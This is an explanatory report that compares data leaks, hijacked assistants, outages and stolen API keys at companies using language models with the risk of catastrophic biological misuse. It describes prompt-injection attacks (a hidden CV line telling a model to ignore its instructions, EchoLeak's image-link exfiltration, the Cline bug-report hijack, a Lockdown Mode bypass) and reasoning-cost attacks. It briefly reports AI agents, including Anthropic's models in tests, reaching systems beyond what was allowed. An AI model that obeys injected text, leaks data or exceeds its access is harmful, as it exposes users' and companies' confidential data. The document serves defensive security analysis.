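# Security risks of deployed language models: data leaks and outages compared with catastrophic misuse

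## The two concerns and the terms of the comparison

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies have built these models into email, search, customer service and programming tools, and the same models can answer hard technical questions in many sciences. This raises two separate security concerns. *Enterprise harm* is the loss an organisation suffers when the AI systems it uses or offers leak data, are hijacked, go down or run up an unexpected bill. *Catastrophic misuse* is the deliberate use of a model to cause mass deaths or damage on a national scale, for example with a biological weapon.

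Both concerns compete for the same limited money, staff and legislators' time, and it is not obvious which deserves more. There are many recorded cases of enterprise harm, most of them limited in size, and almost none of catastrophic misuse, but a single successful biological attack could kill millions. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, noted in *The Adolescence of Technology* that people had already used language models in attacks, though not in biological ones.

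The usual way to compare such dangers is by expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. For a data leak, past events give at least a rough idea of both numbers. For an engineered epidemic, there are no past cases from which to estimate a frequency, and the outcome could be anything from a failed attempt to a global disaster, so any estimate of expected loss depends heavily on a guess. The lack of past cases also doesn't show that the danger is remote, since it is just as consistent with a danger that is new.

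### One request, step by step

Most enterprise harm arises in the system around the model. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count prompts, document search, memory, connected tools, monitoring and human operators as parts of that system. For example, an employee might ask the company's assistant to find which supplier contracts expire this quarter, which requires document search, and to email each supplier a reminder, which requires a connected tool.

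The employee types the request into an application, which the company may have built or may rent from a software vendor. The application puts its standing instructions, the system prompt, before the request. It then searches the company's files and mail for relevant passages and adds those (engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation). It sends all of this to the model as one text. The model often runs on the computers of another company, the model provider. It returns either an answer or a tool call, for instance to open a contract or send an email. If the model calls a tool, the application runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as answer, is an *agent*. The application, and often the provider, also log the prompts and answers.

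| Step | Where data can leave | Where hostile text can enter | Where service can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Staff paste in confidential text; a thief uses a stolen login | The user types an attack | A flood of requests crowds out other users |
| Application | A bug shows one user's chats to another | A link opens the assistant with a ready-made prompt | The application fails or exhausts its budget |
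| Retrieved documents | The search returns files the user should not see | A file, email or web page contains hidden instructions | Very long documents use up capacity |
| Model provider | Another company receives the text and may keep it | A tampered model or software package | The provider has an outage |
| Tools | Emails, sharing links and web requests carry data out | Tool results bring instructions in | A loop of tool calls runs up costs, or a tool deletes data |
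| Logs | Too many people can read stored conversations | An agent later reads a planted error report | Little direct effect |

Data can also leak when an application displays the model's answer, a route that is easy to overlook. Many applications load images automatically. An attacker's text can lead the model to write an image link whose web address contains confidential words. When the employee's software fetches the image, it sends those words to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything. The security firm Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* (July 2026) describes several cases in which researchers made this work.

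How much of the path a company controls depends on whether it rents an assistant or runs its own. Intrinsec notes that a customer who rents one mainly controls settings and access rights. A company that runs its own is also responsible for the servers, the search index and the software packages underneath.

The last column of the table includes both accidents and attacks. *Denial of service* is an attack that makes a service unavailable or very expensive to run by flooding it with requests, or with requests that take an unusual amount of computation. Such requests matter more for language models than for ordinary websites, because a long document or a chain of tool calls can take far more computation than a short question. Natanzi and Tang also count "denial-of-wallet" attacks as denial of service. These run up the owner's bill but may leave the service running. Other attackers look for unprotected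 model servers and use them for free.

### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the assistant, and indirect when the text is in a document, email or web page that the model reads. In a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system can still attack it by hiding a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

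Jailbreaking overlaps with this but is narrower. It means getting a model to break its safety rules. It matters more for catastrophic misuse, where the user is the attacker and wants an answer the developer trained the model not to give.

The comparison in David C's title shows why the problem is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. A language model can't be protected this way, because it receives the company's instructions and the candidate's CV as one stream of text and uses all of it to predict what comes next.

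Developers mark the stream with tags for the system prompt, the user, the model's own reasoning and the tool results, and they train models to give some tags more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep these roles distinct internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity, which tag a passage had. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the parts written in the style of the model's private reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% on average. The figure was 83% with no tags and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. The classifier's results therefore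 followed the style of the text, which an attacker can control, rather than the tags. Text that sounded like a user also registered as user text when it was inside a tool result, which is the situation in indirect injection.

There is also a proof that the difficulty is not just a matter of poor training. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set a modest requirement. A model's decisions to refuse, use a tool or write to memory may depend on what untrusted text means, but not on meaningless differences in how the text is encoded. They proved that a model which processes instructions and data in the same internal representations cannot guarantee this. One step of the proof concerns the best possible guess at whether a given representation came from a trusted or an untrusted source, when both are equally likely.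 Its error rate is

*error = ½ (1 − TV)*

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two groups of representations differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At 0 the guess is a coin toss. At 0.98 it is wrong one time in a hundred, and only at 1 does the error vanish. An attacker, moreover, does not write average text, but looks for text that falls in the overlap.

The overlap is certain for single words, because "write" has the same starting representation in an order as in a quoted email. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap continues deeper in the model, where context has changed the representations, and the gardening experiment gives good reason to accept this. The rest of the proof is that untrusted text feeds into the computation behind the model's decisions, and that finite training cannot cover the endless ways to re-encode a sentence.

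The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't predict how often attacks succeed, which varies widely with the model and the attack. It also doesn't apply to systems that keep the two kinds of text apart by design, or that let ordinary software outside the model decide whether a tool may be used. David C recommends the second approach and, as a rule of thumb, giving a model that is reading someone's text no more privileges than that person has. Even perfect separation wouldn't prevent every attack, though. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can misdirect an agent that follows no instructions from outsiders. For example, an agent whose owner tells it to pay an invoice may pay the wrong account because someone altered the account number.

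### Flaws, incidents and uplift

A *demonstrated flaw* is a weakness shown by researchers. An *incident* is an event in which someone was harmed or a real attacker acted. Reports on AI security often mix the two. Intrinsec sorts its 36 cases into 16 pieces of research and 20 "real-world incidents", but the second group includes a security company's own experiment with a malicious add-on and a published method for extracting system prompts. Both are demonstrated flaws by these definitions. The second group also includes an agent that deleted a company's database, which is an incident even though no attacker was involved.

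Flaws can turn into incidents, and there are signs of this with indirect prompt injection. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to use it against agents, though developing a tool is still some way from causing a loss.

For catastrophic misuse, the closest thing to a demonstrated flaw is *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the internet alone. By mid-2025, according to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. That multiplier means little without the starting likelihood. Tripling could raise the chance of success from one in ten to three in ten, or only from one in a million to three in a million. Uplift also doesn't measure whether anyone will attempt the task.

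### The two positions

Security practitioners mostly worry first about the model's access to company data. Intrinsec says the main near-term risk is the model as a "high-bandwidth interface to enterprise data and actions". A thief with one stolen password no longer has to dig through folders, because the assistant will find and summarise everything the password opens. Current models pose this risk, and ordinary criminals already have a motive to exploit it. The risk grows as companies connect more tools. David C recalls that SQL injection, first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases that few had secured. Safer defaults spread only after a decade of break-ins, and David C fears a similar wave of attacks.

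The argument is weakest on how much language models add to these losses. Some of the losses would have happened without the models, since Intrinsec concedes that many come from phishing, stolen accounts and overly broad access rights, all of which are older than language models.

Amodei makes the fullest case for putting biology first among the ways individuals and small groups could use AI to destroy. Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and the two rarely meet. Someone able to build a biological weapon has probably spent years in training and has a career to lose; the disturbed loner who wants to kill at random usually lacks the skill and discipline. Even the capable exceptions, such as the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which killed 14 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, did not use a contagious agent. A model that could coach an average person through the work for weeks or months,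 correcting mistakes as a technical support line does, would break that link. Amodei ranks cyberattacks lower because they are much less likely to kill and because defenders have a better chance of keeping up. (He is more worried still about powerful groups, states above all, using AI to seize or hold power.)

The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that violent people may not want a weapon that could infect them, cannot pick its victims and takes months of patient work. He answers that terrorists have shown such patience before, and that the motive "only has to materialize once". One attack would be enough to do the damage, but he does not say in this answer whether to expect it within five years or five hundred, and the priority of the risk depends a good deal on that.

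Other heads of AI laboratories seem to share this ranking. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July 2026 that almost all the AI leaders its writers had asked in private named a deadly pathogen as their greatest worry. Axios called that outcome plausible but not likely.

Many of them have signed an open letter organised by two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that the letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), came out on 3 June. The signatories include Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, along with biosecurity researchers such as Kevin Esvelt and Tom Inglesby. They ask Congress to require companies that make custom DNA to check each order for dangerous sequences, verify the customer and keep records. The records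 would let investigators trace a weapon whose maker had ordered it in harmless-looking pieces. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative and also signed the letter, said that AI and DNA synthesis together can "meaningfully lower the barrier to misuse".

The letter supports the biology-first position less strongly than its list of signatories suggests. The signatories call the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed", say that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI, and do not rank biology above other dangers. This helps explain why Sayash Kapoor, a well-known sceptic of AI claims, also signed it. The International AI Safety Report 2026 is similarly cautious. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises it as finding that models can produce laboratory instructions and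 help with failed procedures, but that the effect on real-world risk remains very uncertain because such weapons are hard to make in practice.

Intrinsec ranks the threats to companies that use language models, while Amodei ranks the ways AI could help people cause destruction on a large scale. Neither compares harms like a leaked mailbox with harms like an epidemic, so the two rankings contradict each other less than they first appear to.

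### Kinds of evidence

Comparing the two concerns requires several kinds of evidence. Case reports show that an event can happen and how it unfolded, but they don't reliably show how often such events happen, because companies leave many losses unreported and journalists prefer striking cases. Measurements on systems in use give a better estimate of frequency, at least for the systems being monitored. Controlled experiments can test whether one thing causes another, such as whether a planted email diverts an agent, or whether novices with a model do better in the laboratory than novices without one. They cannot show how many people will attempt an attack.

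Surveys and forecasts record what people have experienced or what they expect. For events that have never happened, an informed guess may be the only number available. Budgets and laws show which concern is getting attention, but not which one should. Theory can show what no defence will achieve and how to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss, but it can't supply the probabilities.

For catastrophic misuse, much of that evidence may come too late to be useful. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* says the International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma", in which governments have to make policy while AI capabilities advance faster than the evidence about them. A company can learn from its first leak and tighten its settings, but waiting for engineered epidemics to learn how frequent they are would risk catastrophic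 harm.

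## Case reports of leaked data and hijacked assistants

Many companies have now had their first leak. In most public cases that caused a loss, the language model worked normally, and the data got out through an open storage folder, a stolen key or an employee's copying and pasting. When an attacker's text did take control of a model, the attacker was usually a researcher who told the developer before telling the public. This weakens the cases as evidence that language models have created a new security problem, though a company that loses customer records is harmed either way.

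In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) sort privacy incidents partly by the model's role. They class the model as "not directly involved" when a thief breaks into a provider's stored chats, and as an "autonomous agent" when an outsider's text steers an assistant into giving data away. They also reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 92% dealt with either models memorising their training data or cryptographic protection of chats. The remaining 8% covered leaks through agents and two other subjects.

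### Text that users hand over

The best-known leak came from Samsung's own employees, with no attacker involved. Samsung's semiconductor division let its engineers use ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and within about three weeks some of them had pasted in confidential source code to get help with faults. Another employee asked it to turn the transcript of a recorded meeting into minutes. Samsung discovered the disclosures itself, limited the length of prompts and then, in May, banned ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices. The text was stored on OpenAI's servers, outside Samsung's control, but no evidence has emerged that a competitor ever saw it.

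How much a paste like that exposes depends on the account. According to Mireshghallah and Li, in 2025 OpenAI trained on chats from free and ordinary paid accounts unless the user opted out, but excluded business customers' chats by default. Even a user who had opted out could release a whole conversation for training by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer. Some business customers also have *zero data retention*, a provider's promise not to store their prompts. These customers were exempt when a US federal court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve consumers' chats, including deleted ones, because of a lawsuit by the New York Times.

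An engineer who pastes code into a private account therefore puts it at more risk than a colleague who pastes the same code into the company's account. Security staff use the term *shadow AI* for the use of AI tools or accounts that the employer has not approved. The Samsung engineers had permission, so they were not using shadow AI, but what they pasted was typical. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* summarises figures in which source code was the most common kind of data that staff sent to outside models.

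Users can also publish a conversation unintentionally. Most chatbots have a button that creates a link to a chat, and search engines may list the page if they find the link. In July 2026, people on Reddit showed how to find shared Claude conversations through Google. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* reported at least 200. Some contained API keys (passwords that programs use to log in to a service) and cryptocurrency wallets, according to International Business Times' *Claude Shared Chats Surface in Search Results* (2026). Mireshghallah and Li mention a much larger but similar case, in which public links exposed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

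### Storage left open at providers

Other leaks occur without any mistake by the user. In October 2026 the research team of Cybernews, a security news site, found that anyone on the internet could open a storage folder belonging to 302.ai, an intermediary that gives customers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models. The folder held 17.6 million files, totalling 22.72 terabytes. Cybernews told the company, which took the files offline. The researchers thought the exposure was probably accidental and found no evidence that criminals had copied anything, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026).

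The total of 22.7 terabytes is a poor measure of the damage, because nearly all of it was images, video and sound. The more sensitive part was much smaller. It included over 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and dates of birth, and over 26,000 compressed archives of conversations and their attached files. Some logs came from the customer-service chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer, whose customers had probably never heard of 302.ai and had no way to judge how well it protected their messages. The companies that made the models were not involved in the failure.

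Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that also passes users' questions to other companies' models, had a similar fault. It kept its data on Firebase, a Google service for app developers, with a setting that let almost anyone log in as an authorised user. An independent researcher who goes by Harry told 404 Media that this gave access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. Harry took a sample of a million messages to check. Some users had asked how to kill themselves painlessly. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) puts the app's user base at over 50 million, so the database covered perhaps half of its users. Harry reported the fault on 20 January 2026 and the company fixed it within hours, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*.

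Open storage folders were leaking data long before chatbots existed, and companies have been slow to learn from these leaks. Two years before the 302.ai case, Cybernews found 346,381 files, including passports and medical records, in an open folder belonging to WotNot, an Indian start-up that builds chatbots for businesses (Cluley, 2024, *AI chatbot startup WotNot leaks 346,000 files, including passports and medical records*). Language models add to this problem mainly because people type things into them, such as thoughts of suicide, that few would put into an ordinary web form.

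### Stolen connections

The theft from Salesloft Drift in August 2025 was a real attack with many victims, one of which published an almost minute-by-minute account. Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, linked it to its clients' accounts at Salesforce, a service where companies keep customer records. For each link, Drift held an access token, a digital key that lets one program into another without a password.

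The thief had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, from March to June 2025, according to The Record's report on findings by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. The thief copied code and looked around for months, then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 8 and 18 August the thief used the tokens to copy records from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the copies for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. The thief seems to have wanted the customer records mainly as a means to further break-ins. Google's investigators first thought that only Salesforce data was at risk, but on 28 August they confirmed that the thief had also read email in a very small number of Google accounts linked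 to Drift.

Cloudflare (2025), which runs network services for websites, used logs to reconstruct a theft of its customer support data. The thief logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August and listed what was there. Over the next two days the thief studied how the support team worked and how much data the system would release at once, stayed away for nearly 48 hours, and then came back to count the support cases. On 17 August the thief copied their text in just over three minutes and deleted the record of the job. Cloudflare learned of the theft six days later from Salesforce and Salesloft. Customers had pasted secrets into their support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had used them.

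The thief used Drift's keys and did not have to trick its chatbot, so a calendar tool with the same keys would have worked equally well. Security Point Break cites Verizon's finding that outside suppliers were involved in 48% of all data breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. But chatbots may well make the problem worse, because they are more useful when they can reach more records. Cloudflare, for example, used Drift to let visitors to its website get in touch, but the key it gave Drift for that purpose also gave access to the text of its support cases.

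The experience of Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, suggests that the damage was avoidable. The Record reported that Okta saw someone try a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account and fail. Cloudflare now advises companies to accept such tokens only from known internet addresses and to give each outside tool only the access it needs. Both precautions would make just as much sense for software without AI.

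### Break-ins through vendors

In October 2026, intruders again got in through ordinary business software, but this time they were AI agents. Cathedral, a security start-up only a few months old, used the agents against Anthropic under a programme that lets outsiders look for weaknesses in the company's security. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they got in through other companies' sales, personnel and IT software. The names of those companies and the flaws in their software are not public.

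Cathedral says that its agents needed less than 12 hours and reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirms that Cathedral entered a "limited set" of systems containing business contacts and some basic account records, but says that Cathedral never reached users' conversations, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12 hours exclude those failed attempts.

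Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did, and of exaggerating what the findings mean for national security. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic also says that its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it has no evidence that anyone else used the flaws. Both companies have a commercial interest in their version. Cathedral, which investors value at $1.4 billion, sells protection against this kind of attack, and Anthropic's customers trust it with their data. Even so, what Anthropic confirms is serious, because outsiders got into the business systems of a leading AI company without having to defeat its models or the software it wrote itself.

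Real attackers took a similar route into Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. They got in through LiteLLM, a free third-party software tool. Mercor now faces several class actions over the personal information it lost, and Meta has paused its contracts with the company, Tom's Hardware reported. The stolen material also revealed how Anthropic named its files and models. A group of outsiders guessed the online location of Mythos from these naming patterns and began using the model, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations.

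Restricting who can use a powerful model is one of the main protections against catastrophic misuse, and in this case an ordinary leak at a supplier helped people get around that restriction. Money spent on preventing leaks can therefore also reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse, at least where the leak is at an AI developer or one of its suppliers.

### Hijacked assistants

EchoLeak was the first widely reported demonstration that indirect prompt injection could work against a major office assistant without the victim clicking on anything. Researchers at the security firm Aim Labs found the vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's email and files, and published it in June 2025.

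The attack begins with an email to an employee. Its instructions are worded as if they were for the employee, which got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. It then follows the email's instructions and leaks confidential details by the image-link route explained earlier. Microsoft had blocked images from unfamiliar sites, but the researchers sent the image request through a Microsoft service that the employee's software trusted. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers.

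EchoLeak bypassed several defences in a row, and only one of them relied on recognising hostile text. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that relies less on recognition. OpenAI designed it on the assumption that some prompt injections will succeed, so it limits the connections through which a hijacked chat could send data out. This follows the advice of security engineers such as David C to put the limits outside the model.

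Within about three months, the security firm Check Point had found a way around Lockdown Mode. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes the weakness, which was in a feature that shows a web page inside the chat. An attacker first had to get a specially written page into the conversation, for example through a shared chat or a customised version of ChatGPT. The application displays such pages in a sealed-off area that can't contact other sites without the user's consent. It also blocked the page's direct attempts to open a new window, but not attempts from a second page nested inside the first. A window opened that way was outside the sealed area and free of Lockdown Mode's limits, so it could send the text of the chat to the attacker. In the desktop application, this required no click. OpenAI fixed the flaw on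 18 September 2026, before Check Point published it, and The Hacker News mentions no criminal use.

Check Point's bypass relied on an ordinary programming mistake, which OpenAI could fix completely. There is no complete fix for the model's tendency to follow instructions in text it should only read. Moving the defence into ordinary software therefore still looks like progress, although it lets attackers look for all the usual software bugs. Another firm, Parameter Labs, had reported a different flaw in the same preview feature a week earlier. That flaw let an attacker take over the account of someone who opened a shared link and clicked once.

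Far fewer public cases involve someone other than a researcher using prompt injection against a company. The clearest is probably the case of Cline, a programming assistant whose makers used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. In February 2026 the researcher Adnan Khan published a way to hijack that agent by putting instructions in the title of a bug report. After several more steps, an attacker could obtain the keys for releasing new versions of Cline. Eight days later an unknown intruder released an unauthorised version, apparently using the same method. For about eight hours, developers who updated Cline also got OpenClaw, a second AI agent, without asking for it.

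OpenClaw is legitimate software, so the damage seems to have been slight. The attacker could have used the same access to deliver a program that steals passwords. The case also shows how soon an incident can follow once the details of a demonstrated flaw are public.

### Customer chatbots

Two stories about customer-service chatbots appear in many lists of AI security failures, but only one involved an attack. In that case, in December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, told its ChatGPT-based assistant to agree with anything the customer said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. The visitor then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the assistant agreed. This was a successful direct prompt injection, but the visitor was joking, the dealer sold no car at that price, and the main harm was embarrassment.

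Air Canada lost money because its chatbot made a mistake, not because anyone attacked it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It wrongly answered that passengers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket. Air Canada refused the refund and later argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

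The Air Canada case was a plain error, though some lists of security incidents include it. Moffatt asked an honest question, and no confidential information leaked. It may not even have been a language-model failure, since the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT and Air Canada's chatbot may well have been of an older type. The ruling still matters for security because, if a company must stand by what its chatbot tells customers, the next person who talks a chatbot into offering a bargain may seriously intend to claim it. A court would probably be less sympathetic to a customer who had dictated the chatbot's answer.

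### Incidents, flaws and missing cases

The table sorts the main cases by the earlier definitions, where an incident must involve a real attacker or harm to someone.

| Case | What the model did | Who acted | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, 2023 | Answered normally | Staff, by mistake | Incident, no known misuse |
| Chevrolet dealer, 2023 | Followed a user's instructions | A prankster | Demonstrated flaw |
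| Air Canada, 2022–24 | Gave a wrong answer, if it was a language model | Nobody | Incident, but not a security one |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Followed instructions in an email | Researchers | Demonstrated flaw |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Nothing | A thief | Incident |
| Cline, 2026 | Apparently followed instructions in a bug report | An unknown intruder | Incident |
| Mercor, 2026 | Nothing | Intruders | Incident |
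| Lockdown Mode, 2026 | Displayed a hostile page | Researchers | Demonstrated flaw |
| 302.ai, 2026 | Nothing | Researchers, as far as anyone knows | Demonstrated flaw, unless others copied the files |
| Cathedral, 2026 | Nothing on Anthropic's side | Researchers' AI agents | Demonstrated flaw |

Cathedral is the hardest case to classify. Its staff were researchers taking part in an official programme, but their agents read real people's salaries, and Anthropic says they broke the rules. Someone who counts that as harm would call it an incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that also distinguishes between actual and potential harm. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) concerns tests in which Anthropic's models got into real companies' systems because the test environments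 were badly configured. The monitor lists this as an incident on the ground that the harm was "realized, not just potential". An AI system writes these judgements from press articles, so the monitor includes only incidents that journalists have covered.

Of the ten cases, only Cline combines a hijacked model with a real intruder. This does not show that such attacks are rare, because they can be hard to detect. Copying a database leaves traces, yet Cloudflare did not learn of the Drift theft until its suppliers told it. An assistant that sends out a summary after reading a hostile email looks much like one doing its job, so many companies would not notice the attack and the press would never report it.

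Organisations that notice a leak often don't disclose it. The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the Drift theft might have affected, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". In September, after the investigators had published their findings, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact. Some of the 700 may have lost nothing, so the true figure is known only to be between 22 and 700, even though this case was unusually well investigated. Two of the companies that confirmed an impact, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, sell security, and their customers expect them to be frank about breaches.

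Demonstrated flaws, by contrast, are over-reported, because publishing them builds researchers' reputations and wins customers for security firms. A clever attack that harmed nobody may get more attention than a damaging theft. A list compiled from the news will therefore include too many flaws and too few losses, though no one knows by how much.

Even a complete list of losses would not give a rate, because a rate also requires the number of companies that used the same systems without harm. Case reports almost never include that number. Harry, the researcher who found the Chat & Ask AI leak, came closest by testing 200 iPhone apps for the same Firebase fault. Hackread reported that 103 of them had it. That share is alarming, but it covers one fault in one set of consumer apps, and the number of apps that were exposed may be very different from the number that had data stolen.

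## Case reports of outages at AI services

Attackers have caused few of the well-documented outages at AI services. Providers blamed attacks for two, at ChatGPT in November 2023 and at the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. No major provider seems to have blamed an attack for an outage in 2026. Outages have become more frequent, but where the cause is public, it is usually a faulty setting, failed maintenance or overload. Criminals play a larger part in the theft of access to models, a related problem that can leave the owner with a very large bill.

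### Floods, expensive requests and stolen keys

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods an online service with traffic from many machines at once until its servers or connections can't keep up. The machines usually form a botnet, a network of infected devices under one attacker's control. Attackers can also send small queries to other people's servers with the victim's address forged as the return address, so that the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Cloudflare (2026) blocked about 5,300 attacks an hour on network connections in the first half of 2026. More than 90% ended within ten minutes, but even a short attack can disrupt a service for hours or days.

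Requests that take a lot of computation can overload a service with less traffic. As *ThinkTrap* (2025) explains, a model reads the whole prompt in one pass but needs a separate pass for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so a long answer takes far more computation than a short one. The gap is widest for reasoning models, which write long working notes before they answer.

*ReasoningBomb* (2026) describes a way to generate short puzzles that make models produce extremely long reasoning. As in the network attacks with forged addresses, a small input produces a disproportionately large output. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), these puzzles made models write 18,759 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as ordinary queries did. The table shows what that could cost, assuming $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

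| Request | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual question | 200 | 300 | 0.34 cents |
| Ordinary reasoning question | 200 | 2,900 | 2.94 cents |
| Attacker's puzzle | 200 | 18,759 | 18.80 cents |

The puzzle takes about 55 times as many resources to answer as the factual question, although the two are equally long. A provider that limits only the number of requests would treat them alike, so it also has to limit the tokens each user can use.

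The survey also describes OverThink, a method in which the attacker hides decoy puzzles in public web pages and doesn't have to send the request. An assistant that reads such a page works through the puzzles and may use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens. Its answer to the user is still correct, so the owner may not notice the attack until the bill arrives. Both methods have been demonstrated, but no provider seems to have linked a public outage to either.

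Stolen API keys have already cost their owners money, because a key's owner is billed for any use of a model made with it. In May 2024 the security firm Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for running models on someone else's account with stolen cloud credentials. Business Standard (2026) distinguishes this from "cost harvesting", a denial-of-wallet attack that uses the stolen access. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) notes that an attacker can also exhaust the victim's quota, which stops the victim's own applications from using the model.

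The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) reports one campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. SiliconANGLE adds that the intruder gave administrator rights to a compromised account and filled in the form the cloud provider requires before unlocking its models. At the prices assumed above, that many requests would cost about $680 if they were short questions and about $37,600 if they were the attacker's puzzles, so the number of requests alone is a poor guide to the loss.

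The bills can be ruinous for small firms. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, describes a team of three developers in Mexico whose key someone misused for two days in February 2026. The team said that Google had not offered to reduce the charge. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), the owner of a Brazilian tyre shop reports that Google charged $7,500 within an hour in June 2026, although the shop's website normally cost about $44 a month. The key dated from 2021 and served only to display a map on the public site. It gained access to Gemini when the owner later enabled Gemini for an internal tool, and the owner says no warning appeared.

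These are the victims' own accounts, but they are better evidence than Sysdig's worst-case estimate of a $46,000 daily loss, which articles about LLMjacking often cite. MSSP Alert mentions an actual victim who owed $30,000 after three hours. A hard spending limit would prevent such bills, but it would also let a thief shut down the owner's applications by using up the budget.

### The attacks on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

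OpenAI began reporting problems with ChatGPT on 7 November 2023. The next day the service was down for about 90 minutes. Sam Altman first attributed the problems to heavy interest in new features, according to *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI*. OpenAI later blamed "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack", as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack*. A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility and cited, among other reasons, OpenAI's alleged cooperation with Israel.

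OpenAI did not name an attacker, and Bloomberg could not verify Anonymous Sudan's claim of responsibility (Insurance Journal, 2023). An attack is still the most likely cause of the outage, since OpenAI could see the traffic and had little to gain from inventing one. Many security analysts thought the group was a Russian front, but in October 2024 US prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running it. The damage was limited. When the group claimed further attacks in December 2023, Axios' *Anonymous Sudan hacking group sets sights on ChatGPT* (2023) described such floods of traffic as more of a nuisance and thought it unlikely that the group was breaking into OpenAI's internal networks.

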